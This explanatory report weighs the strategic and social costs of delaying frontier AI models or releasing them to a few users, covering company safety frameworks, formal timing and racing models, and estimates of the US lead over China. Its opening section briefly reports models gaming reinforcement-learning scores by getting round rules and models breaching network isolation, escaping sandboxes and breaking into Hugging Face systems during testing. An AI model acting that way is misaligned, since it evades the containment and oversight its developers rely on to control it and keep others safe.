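# Delaying frontier AI models or releasing them to a few: strategic and social costs

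## The options and what each holds back

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. By late 2026, the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back models they had already trained, and their employees disagreed about what to do next. Some thought more safety work would make the models fit for release, some proposed keeping them for internal use or opening them for a few purposes such as mathematics, and some wanted to stop training new models.

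The news site Axios based its account of this dispute on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal discussions, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced a general halt. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol a week before the Axios report, and Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) distinguishes these models from the unreleased systems under debate.

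"Delay" can refer to different stages of a model's development and release. A developer that has delayed a model may not have started training it, or may have finished it months ago and used it for its own research without selling it. Different people lose out in each case, so claims about a delay need to be specific about the stage.

### From pretraining to general release

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns general patterns from a very large body of data, and all later stages build on the result. Anthropic delayed this stage by six weeks for new frontier models to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the decision was unrelated to any particular security incident.

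Later training teaches the pretrained model to carry out tasks. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes repeated attempts and receives higher scores for the results its developer wants. Axios's sources trace part of the present trouble to this training, because a capable model can learn to raise its score by getting round the rules. OpenAI has stopped work at this stage more than once. In August 2026 it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it trained and tested at smaller scale, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). From 20 September to 1 October it stopped both training and evaluating its most capable models after an internal research model breached network isolation, according to unwire.hk's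 *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026).

The next stage is internal deployment, in which the developer uses its model for its own work, including research on the next model. Outsiders tend to overlook this stage because nothing visible happens. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats it as a separate stage between research and external deployment. For research, the paper emphasizes sandboxes, closed environments that are supposed to contain the model. For internal deployment, it emphasizes close monitoring and tests of alignment, meaning whether the model keeps to what its developers intend.

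External deployment can be limited or general. In a limited release, the developer gives the model, or its riskiest functions, only to selected outside users, usually with monitoring and conditions. Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026) describes how Google began this way with Gemini 4 Argon, which went first to chosen cybersecurity workers, with paying customers to follow after further safety tests. A general release offers the model to any paying or registered user, with whatever safeguards the developer has built in. A developer can release the same model both ways at once. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same underlying model, but Fable, the more widely available version, adds safeguards in biology, cybersecurity and AI research.

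The order is less tidy in practice because developers test unfinished versions during training. These tests can also do damage. An unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* describes that breach as one of several in which models escaped their sandboxes during testing.

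### What each option leaves running

A developer with doubts about a model can intervene at any of these stages. It can also let the model proceed with mitigations, which are measures that lower risk while the model is in use, such as access limits, monitoring or refusal of dangerous requests.

| Option | Who can use the model | Risks that continue | Benefits that stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postpone training | Nobody can use the stronger model; earlier models stay in use | Risks from existing models, and from rivals that keep training | Everything the stronger model would have done, including safety research |
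| Postpone internal use | Only the staff who test it | Accidents during tests; theft of the stored model | Faster research at the developer, and all outside use |
| Keep the model internal | The developer's staff and its automated agents | Loss of control inside the company; theft; capability growth out of public view | Sales, outside users' gains, preparation by defenders, most outside checking |
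| Limited release | Staff and selected outsiders | All the internal risks, plus misuse or leaks through an approved user | Gains to everyone not on the list |
| General release with safeguards | Any paying or registered user | All the internal risks, plus misuse by people who defeat the safeguards, and distillation (rivals training on the model's outputs) | Functions that the safeguards block, for legitimate users as well |

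Keeping a model internal, the middle row, is less cautious than it may sound because it removes only the risks that come from outside users, as an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios. For harm from the kinds of misaligned behaviour it considers known or dependent on context, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judges catastrophe from external use unlikely compared with internal use. That comparison does not cover deliberate misuse, where having more users increases the risk.

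Only the first row slows the growth of capabilities directly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says he wants the industry to slow down enough to steer, which he calls pacing. He regards stopping AI development as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Pacing keeps development going at a rate that safety work can match, whereas a pause stops a defined activity for a time or until a condition is met. Under either, the developer has to decide what to do with the models it already has.

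### Costs, and what to measure them against

The cost of an option is the value of a stated alternative minus the value of the option, for one party over one period. The cost of delaying a release by six weeks, for example, depends on what would otherwise have happened in those weeks.

What a developer loses by keeping a finished model internal for two months depends on what it would have done instead. Compared with an immediate general release, it loses two months of sales to all customers. Compared with a limited release to a dozen large customers, it loses only the sales to those dozen. If the realistic alternative is a release that ends in a serious incident and a withdrawal, the delay might save money. The private and social costs of the same delay can also differ widely. When a competitor sells a model nearly as good, users can switch and lose only the difference between the two products,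 but the developer that waited still loses those customers.

The baseline option, release with safeguards, also takes resources and time. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring requires extra computing equal to about 20% of the computing it monitors, and said that tighter security in its research environments had caused significant costs and delays for frontier research.

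When AI companies describe their sacrifices, they usually don't specify what would have happened otherwise. According to InfoCom, OpenAI says that suspending training and evaluation hurt it competitively, and that it did so without knowing whether other laboratories held themselves to comparable standards. The pause set OpenAI back only to the extent that its rivals continued their work, and at least one of them delayed some of its own pretraining. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead. That may be true, but the size of the sacrifice depends on what customers and competitors would have done in the meantime.

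A lead is the time by which one developer's or country's best model is ahead of a rival's, and its size depends on whether released or unreleased models are compared. Postponing pretraining delays every later stage unless the developer makes up the time. If a company instead finishes a model and keeps it internal, it may fall behind commercially while keeping or even extending its lead in unreleased models, because the model continues to help build its successor. Some of the commercial lead can also benefit the public. Amodei argues that a company at the front has more influence on others to adopt its safety practices, though he concedes that being at the front also speeds up the field.

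The simplest cost is lost revenue, which falls on the developer first. The benefits to users are wider, and some reach them without a release. Exame reports that an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with help from an unreleased version of Claude, and that the communities behind the proof-checking software Lean said they had verified it. Everyone can read the proof, but only people inside the company could have asked the model for it.

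Releasing a model only to people who secure software gives them a head start to find and repair flaws before attackers have a similar model. If the developer withholds the model completely, defenders get no head start, and if a rival then releases a similar model to everybody, defenders and attackers start at the same time.

Delay also postpones what developers and the public learn from use. OpenAI's safety rules treat any single round of capability testing as a lower bound on the capabilities that may emerge once people use a model. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, cites the more general Collingridge dilemma, that a technology's effects are often hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. This is a reason to allow some real use early, but how much is unclear. A few hundred monitored users may teach a developer most of what it needs to know, or they may miss the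 misuse that only a large and hostile public would think of.

Unequal access and changes in trust are harder to measure. In a limited release, the developer decides who gets the stronger tool, and Xataka points out that nobody outside the company can audit the criteria. Restricted access also makes the developer's claims about its model harder to verify, at a time when the industry is asking for more trust. A company can gain trust by holding back a model it could have sold. It can also lose trust if people suspect it is using safety as a cover for protecting a commercial advantage, or if it promises to wait and then withdraws the promise.

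### What the companies' own rules require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which capabilities trigger which precautions. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. It addresses only severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High makes existing dangers significantly worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. In cybersecurity, this requirement also applies to large-scale internal use. A model at Critical creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent and needs safeguards during development, regardless of release plans.

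For Critical models, the framework also requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This clause is narrower than its wording suggests, because OpenAI itself writes the specification that ends the halt. An internal Safety Advisory Group then recommends whether the safeguards are sufficient, company leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI may consult outside experts but does not need their agreement.

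The first case came on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated the model Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The post also sets out the safeguards that such capabilities require, which is presumably why OpenAI considers the halt condition met. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold* reports that by 27 October the company was selling a second Critical-level model, GPT-6.1 Terra, to all its Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu subscribers, with the protections it had built for Astra. In practice, the Critical label has meant stronger safeguards but has not kept a model off general release.

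The framework lets OpenAI lower its safeguards in response to a rival. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable protections. It may then adjust its own requirements on three conditions: the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI acknowledges it publicly, and OpenAI keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and provides information to support that claim. A less conspicuous route is through the advisory group, which considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not state the three conditions there.

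An earlier version of Anthropic's equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, said that the company would delay AI development that might be dangerous. Under the revision of 24 February 2026, Anthropic would not stop developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. The company cited the speed of AI development and the lack of federal agreement on regulation. It also committed to new measures, including a published safety roadmap and outside review of its risk reports.

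In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi credits Anthropic with announcing the policy change openly and in advance, but argues that the change broke promises people had relied on and made later coordination between companies and governments harder. A companion post by thezvi describes the new policy as more a plan of action than a set of commitments. The plan separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic is also meant to disclose in its risk reports when a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the danger already posed by rivals' models. Anthropic's defence is that one company stopping while others continue may leave the world no safer. This is a serious argument when the rival's model really is comparable, so it matters a great deal who makes that comparison, and so far Anthropic makes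 it.

Anthropic's competitor clause, as reported, applies when a rival releases a system, while OpenAI's also covers a system that a rival has developed but not released, although rigorous confirmation would be difficult for a model that no outsider can test. OpenAI's clause also requires its safeguards to remain better than the rival's; neither The Indian Express nor thezvi mentions such a requirement in Anthropic's. With both clauses in force, a general release by one company can weaken the other's obligation to wait.

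OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework. The 2025 version had stated that OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical, but Astra evidently reached that level before the update. Help Net Security was still citing the April 2025 version on 27 October, and no replacement seems to have appeared by the end of November. By August, Anthropic had changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, but the list of changes in its *Risk Report* does not include the competitor exception. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 19 October the company removed a completed goal on testing its own safeguards from its roadmap. It is unclear whether the policy itself has changed since then. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026),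 an AI-written news item, the Financial Times reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of the policy before its stock-market listing, but that would mean Anthropic had applied the existing rules, not that it had revised them.

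## Models of when waiting is worth its cost

The simplest model of delay has one developer, one finished AI model and a choice of release dates. Waiting pays if the expected harm it prevents is larger than the benefits it postpones plus anything it loses to rivals:

(fall in probability of harm × size of harm) > (benefit per month × months of delay) + loss to rivals

Both sides must be expressed in the same unit, which is already difficult because the left side may be measured in deaths and the right side in subscriptions.

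### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An immediate general release has a 2% chance of causing a serious accident, which would do 1,000 units of harm, so its expected harm is 20 units. The AI model yields 1 unit of benefit a month.

Suppose the developer delays the release by three months and its safety work cuts the risk to 1.4%. Users lose 3 units of benefit and the expected harm falls to 14, so the total loss is 17. In a three-month limited release, selected users keep 40% of the benefits, so the lost benefit is 1.8, but their use adds 1 unit of expected harm. If the developer learns enough from them to cut the later risk to 1.3%, the total loss is 1.8 + 1 + 13 = 15.8, the lowest of the options.

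Small changes reverse the order:

| Option | Original numbers | Limited release adds 3 of exposure | Delay loses 4 to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate general release | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Three-month delay | 17 | 17 | 21 |
| Three-month limited release | 15.8 | 17.8 | 15.8 |

If the selected users are riskier than expected, delay is the best option. If a rival takes enough of the market during the delay, waiting costs more than releasing at once. The last column assumes that a limited release loses nothing to rivals. If it also lost 4, it would cost 19.8, barely less than an immediate release.

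The result is just as sensitive to how much the safety work reduces the risk. Delay beats immediate release only if three months of work bring the risk below 1.7%. A developer would therefore have to know a small risk, and how much its work would reduce it, to within a few tenths of a percentage point.

So far in this section, waiting has helped by making the AI model safer, but it can also help by showing that the model was already safe. Suppose the 2% is an average of two possibilities: a 20% chance that the model has a flaw that causes the accident one time in ten, and an 80% chance that it has no flaw. A one-month test loses 1 unit of benefit and always finds the flaw if there is one, and a repair loses another 10. Testing first then has an expected loss of 1 + (0.2 × 10) = 3, compared with 20 for releasing at once. Waiting for information has value only if the information can change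 the decision. If the developer would release the model whatever the test found, the expected loss would be 21, because the test would delay the release without reducing the risk.

### Future generations or people alive now

When the possible harm is human extinction, whether waiting is worth its cost depends mostly on whose lives count. In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) counts the people who could live if humanity settled the surrounding galaxies, and concludes that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Even on his most conservative estimate, each second of delay forgoes more than ten trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people can realistically cause lasts years or decades. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be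 worth a delay of more than ten million years.

On this view, almost any delay passes the break-even test if it lowers the total risk of extinction, but it may not. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could protect people from other dangers, such as engineered diseases. Delaying it gives researchers more time to make it safe but leaves humanity exposed to those dangers for longer. Delay tends to lower the total risk only if AI accounts for a large enough share of that risk.

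Bostrom had already noted in 2003 that speed matters more if only actual people count, because those alive today may die before the benefits arrive. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works this case out. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If superintelligence succeeded and kept everybody as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, life expectancy would be around 1,400 years. Given a choice between launching now and never launching, a probability x of killing everyone is worth accepting if

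(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to the remaining 40, the same calculation would give a threshold of 33%.

With the option to launch later, Bostrom assumes that safety work reduces the risk by a constant percentage each year while people continue to die of other causes. The delay that maximizes expected years of life is

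t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, m₀ is today's annual death rate (1 in 40), and m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. The formula gives these delays:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
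|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 0.6 years | 0.7 years |
| 20% | None | 0.7 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

The optimal delay is longest when the initial risk is high and safety progress is fairly slow. If progress is very fast, the delay is short because the work is soon done. If progress is very slow, the optimal delay is zero, even at a 50% risk of killing everyone, because people would die during the wait while safety barely improved.

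In Bostrom's model, giving less weight to years in the distant future usually lengthens the best delay, since most of the 1,400 years are distant, while a better quality of life after success shortens it. He also finds that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable, so no single date is best for everyone alive today.

These results are not a recommendation. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that other important factors would matter to an overall judgment, and that he had planned a second analysis aimed at minimizing existential risk but set it aside. In the paper's LessWrong discussion, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom says he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view. Häggström, in *Full Speed Ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as an argument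 for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Anyone who gives even modest weight to future generations would wait much longer than the times in the table, provided that waiting reduces the risk.

An earlier timing model, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021), also weighs the risk of launching against the background risk of not launching. Binder was surprised how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and argues that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger risks. A developer may therefore break even at a different level of risk than everyone else, even when its leaders expect to die in the same catastrophe.

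### How much risk economic growth can justify

Longer lives are only one possible benefit. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts from living standards. In his basic model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption at a rate g and carries a probability δ of ending human existence. Society should keep using the AI until

v(c*) = g/δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States, Jones puts a year of life at about $250,000 and consumption per person at about $40,000, so v is about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and each additional purchase matters less to them.

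Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and the risk is 1% a year, so that g/δ is 10. Society should then use AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly additional consumption loses its value:

| Risk aversion | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
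| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

Someone with a risk aversion of 1 would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. With a risk aversion of 2, the acceptable risk is only 4% for the same technology. If the yearly risk doubles to 2%, the ratio of growth to risk (g/δ) falls to 5. That is below the value of a year of life today, which is 6 times annual consumption, so society should not use the AI at all in any of Jones's three cases. Using it stops being worthwhile at a yearly risk of about 1.7%. Jones describes his two risk levels as "completely made up" and says that current uncertainty surely includes both.

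An exception to this caution arises if AI also lengthens lives, because that benefit is in the same units as the loss and doesn't lose its value the way additional consumption does. Jones finds that large risks can then become acceptable, even to people who are quite risk-averse about money. This result is close to Bostrom's 2026 one, and the two disagree more about what AI would deliver than about extinction.

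Jones's basic model covers when to stop, but not whether to start later. It assumes that the danger per year stays the same however long society waits, so a delay gains nothing. Houlden's extension of Jones's paper (2024), *The AI Dilemma*, adds pauses to the model. According to an August 2025 update, the code for the optimal pauses contained an error, and for some settings the corrected code gives a pause where the original gave none, even though the theory and assumptions are the same.

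### Adopting gradually while learning

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one. The new technology may lead to a disaster, in which case some of the sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. The paper gives secondary education as an example, where removing language models may be impossible once they are in use, even if they turn out to harm learning.

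A sector should adopt the technology when

yearly gain > (belief that a disaster is coming × its yearly arrival rate × chance of being stuck) × loss from being stuck

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the old technology produces 1 unit a year and the new one 1.2. If a disaster is coming, it has a 10% chance of arriving each year, and a sector that has adopted the new technology then has a 50% chance of being stuck with it. A stuck sector loses the old technology's output for good, which is worth 20 at a discount rate of 5%. It also suffers damage that exceeds the new technology's output by 0.6 a year. If this excess grows by 2% a year, it is worth another 20, for a total loss of 40. The sector should adopt once the belief in a coming disaster falls below 10%, because the expected yearly loss (belief × 10% × 50% × 40) is then less than the yearly gain of 0.2.

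If the new technology grows by 4% a year, its damage grows faster too, so the loss rises to 80 and the sector should wait until the belief falls below 5%. Acemoglu and Lensman show more generally that faster improvement in a technology can justify slower adoption. A short delay also forgoes relatively little when most of the benefits lie in the future. The result depends on damage growing in proportion to the technology's power. If harm were capped, faster growth would strengthen the case for adopting early.

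Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one will happen. With the numbers above, an estimate of 20% falls to 10% after about eight years. Adoption should therefore begin in the sectors with the least potential for harm and spread as confidence grows. Firms left to themselves adopt too quickly because they don't bear all the damage. Taxes that differ by sector could correct this. If governments can't set such taxes, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

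In this model, society learns at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. The paper defends this as a simplification, since people can recognize many misuses without widespread adoption. The assumption matters a great deal for AI releases. If learning comes with time, a developer can withhold its model completely and still find out what it needs to know, but if learning comes from use, withholding the model delays it and makes a limited release more attractive. In the worked example, limited release reduced the risk to 1.3% rather than 1.4% only because the developer was assumed to learn something from its users.

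Bostrom's 2026 paper instead models a developer who learns about the risk through tests. The initial risk may be any of seven values between 1% and 99%, all equally likely. Each time safety work has reduced the risk by a fifth, the developer runs a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk. A system with a 20% chance of killing everyone therefore passes four times out of five. Such tests can distinguish a terrible system from one that isn't obviously terrible, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. They still improve the outcome. The best plan is to launch soon after repeated passes and keep working after failures, rather than to set a launch date in advance.

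### Waiting early or waiting late

Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after a powerful system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it in their work, rather than study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. He assumes a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fairly rapid progress, and then a slowdown once the easier problems are solved. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

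The economist Li Gan (2026) mostly finds the opposite timing in his working paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. He models a laboratory from when AI fully automates software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which takes 18 months at full speed. The laboratory divides its computing power among customers, research on capabilities, and research on safety.

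Gan separates two kinds of danger. One comes from operating the current AI model and grows with every month of use. The other comes from each step to a stronger model. A pause in capability research stops the second but leaves the first. The value of one more month of pause, measured in danger avoided, is

(safety knowledge gained in the month × danger still ahead) − danger of standing still

At the start, the current model is fairly harmless and almost all of the danger is still to come, so a month's pause is worth a lot. That value then falls, and with the usual amount of safety research during the pause, it turns negative just before month 16. By then the current model is very dangerous, and little future danger remains for new knowledge to reduce.

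In Gan's main scenario, a 12-month pause at the start, with the freed computing power going to safety research, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. No later start does better. Gan then assumes that safety research becomes three times as productive on the strongest models and that half of what researchers learn early becomes useless later. Under these assumptions, it is best to start the pause in the ninth month, but this reduces the probability of catastrophe only slightly, to 27% from the 30% expected with an immediate pause.

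Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what the AI does during the pause. In Bostrom's main model, the catastrophe can happen only at launch, so a finished system is safe while researchers study it. In Gan's model, the laboratory keeps using its AI throughout the pause. A developer that confines a new system to a few isolated tests is closer to Bostrom's case, while one that gives the system to thousands of its own automated agents is closer to Gan's, even if no customer has used it.

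The value of waiting also depends on what the developer does with the time. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory that moves its capability research to safety learns at 2.16 times the usual rate, while one that uses all its computing power to serve customers learns at half the usual rate. If the research produces nothing, a pause only prolongs exposure to the current model.

Gan uses the same model to ask whether a regulator could promise both a limit on monthly risk and a limit on delay. The final AI model starts out about 57 times as dangerous as the risk limit allows, so safety research has to halve its danger nearly six times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes about 17 months. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus a permitted delay of 12. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, the work takes more than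 30 months and no policy can keep both promises.

One policy works if productivity is at least 69%. The laboratory spends the first year entirely on safety, then follows its original development path a year late, with all spare computing power going to safety research. At 69%, it leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Customers receive nothing until month 30 and lose 13% of the value of five years of service. If productivity is as high as Gan's main scenario assumes, a version with 7.5 months of initial learning reduces that loss to about 4%.

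These percentages look more precise than they are. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, along with its judgment that the figure would fall to about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. He then treated that regime as a 12-month pause and chose a value for the productivity of safety research that would produce the 40%. The large benefit of pausing is therefore partly an assumption. Gan says that nobody has measured this productivity. Amodei argues that it is much higher with today's models than it was a few years ago, but as Gan notes, that doesn't give a regulator a number to rely on.

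### When a rival chooses too

Gan models the rival as a fixed limit on delay. In reality, rivals respond to what the leader does. If a rival also waits, the loss of 4 in the worked example disappears and the loss from delay is again 17. If the rival responds to the leader's caution by hurrying, the loss of 4 may grow and the less careful developer may release its model first.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this as a game in which several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its speed is its capability minus its safety level. The fastest team wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster for everyone.

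Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 minus the team's enmity, and a disaster at 0. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. The leader would like to be perfectly safe, but the follower can overtake it by being less careful. To win, the follower must choose a safety level more than 0.3 below the leader's. Winning at that level is worth the leader's safety level minus 0.3, while losing is worth the leader's safety level multiplied by (1 − enmity). The follower is tempted to overtake whenever the leader's safety level is above

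lead / enmity

With an enmity of 1, the leader can therefore sustain a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. With an enmity of 0.5, it can reach 0.6, and the chance falls to 40%. With an enmity of 0.3 or less, it can be completely safe. The same lead allows a developer more caution when its rivals mind less about losing.

When teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, they all choose the same safety level, which is the range of possible capabilities divided by (number of teams × enmity), up to a maximum of 1. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them increases. A wider range of capabilities raises safety because skill and luck then decide the race, and cutting corners brings less advantage.

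The paper's best-known conclusion is that information makes the race more dangerous: the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities, the more risk they take. For two teams, its assumptions lead to these average chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Narrow range of capabilities (0 to 0.5), enmity 0.5 | Wide range of capabilities (0 to 2), enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0% |
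| Only their own capability | 78% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

In both cases, the danger is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's. But once teams know their own, learning the rival's can either raise or lower the danger. A leader who discovers that the rival is far behind can be careful and still expect to win, while two teams that discover they are level cut their precautions sharply. The general warning against information is therefore too strong. Developers already know much about their own models, so the practical choice is between the last two rows, which differ in whether teams also know their rival's capability. The effect of that openness depends on how close the race is and how hostile the teams are.

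The game ends when one team wins, which limits what we can learn from it about releases. AI companies sell one model after another, and a follower can learn from a leader's published work or train on its outputs. A company can also build a model first and release it last. Speed and safety trade off one for one in the game, so it can't represent safety research that takes little time or helps every team.

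Bostrom's 2026 paper considers a leader that uses some or all of its lead to take additional precautions. He finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new enforcement system and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But it can last only as long as the lead. Bostrom puts current leads at a few months and says it is unclear who is ahead. A longer pause would need the competitor's agreement or government intervention, which would bring other risks, including secret programmes, a shift of the work to the military, and a temporary ban that becomes permanent.

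### The overhang objection

A pause in training doesn't stop chip factories, and it may not stop researchers from finding better methods. The overhang objection is that capabilities may jump when the pause ends if computing power and methods have accumulated while nobody used them to train frontier models. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could do more harm than good, and adds that people would have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems first. In the extreme case, a pause lasts so long that dangerous models can run on consumer hardware, where no government could control them. McAleese also says a hardware overhang could increase the risk from AI.

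The objection is strongest against a general pause in training during which chip production continues. It is weaker against a single company's pause, because rivals keep using their own chips and the field keeps advancing. It hardly applies when a developer delays only the release of a finished model, since training and internal use continue. Customers may still see a jump from an old model to one two generations ahead.

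The best reply is to control how fast development resumes. Gan's model, which assumes that computing power quadruples in a year, shows how this could work. A laboratory that restarts a year late can follow its original development path with one eighth of its computing power instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research or customers. The accumulated chips are an advantage as long as the laboratory keeps to its original pace.

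In Gan's simulations, a 12-month pause at the start, followed by the original pace, leaves a 15% chance of catastrophe. A similar pause that starts six weeks later and ends with a return to the full share of capability research leaves a 20% chance. The faster restart explains at most part of that five-point difference, because the later start also contributes.

In this reply, Gan assumes that the laboratory obeys the rule, but a company that comes out of a pause with four times as much computing power has a strong reason to use it, particularly if its rivals do. Controlling the restart requires someone who can see how companies divide their computing power and enforce a limit. The result also doesn't cover better methods that outsiders discover during the pause. If investors believed that the pause would last, they might buy fewer chips, which would shrink the overhang.

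### Missing measurements and missing options

Across the formal models, waiting is worth more when the possible harm is irreversible, when safety work makes fast enough progress, and when the decision can change as people learn more. The results don't show that any of these conditions holds for a particular AI model. Jones invented his risk levels, Gan borrowed his from forecasters, and Bostrom tabulated values from 1% to 99% to cover the full range of possibilities, including some he says may be unrealistically extreme. Estimates of leads and lost revenue can supply part of the right-hand side of the break-even formula. The fall in risk on the left-hand side is much harder to measure, and in most of these models the result depends on it.

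The published models largely leave out limited release. Bostrom acknowledges that deployment may be gradual but models it as a single launch. Gan divides computing power among uses but doesn't distinguish between customers. Acemoglu and Lensman come closest, because sectors in their model adopt the technology at different times. But they sort uses by the harm they could do, and a developer choosing its first customers also has to judge who can be trusted. In the worked example, limited release had the smallest total loss because of three invented figures: the 40% of benefits it preserved, the 1 unit of exposure it added, and the 1.3% risk that remained afterwards. None of the published models gives a value for any of these.

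## Estimates of the lead, revenue and benefits lost to a delay

Most estimates of the competitive cost of a delay concern the lead of American AI developers over Chinese ones. The best-known estimate, a lead of about seven months, comes from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single index of capability. For each day since 2023, Epoch takes the score of the best Chinese model and uses release dates to work out how long ago the best American model was last at or below that score. It treats scores within one point as equal.

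OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the first Chinese model to beat its score came out 14 months later, in May 2024. That was the largest gap in Epoch's data, which run to December 2025. The smallest was four months. The gap grows by a day each day until a stronger Chinese model comes out, and then it drops.

Newer comparisons mostly give a smaller gap. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months on the same index. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this roughly compares the US and China. The UK's AI Security Institute puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The gap may have widened again by November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are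 under threat as models may fall behind* gives an estimate of up to nine months, because the US government had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and American developers had made their models harder to copy.

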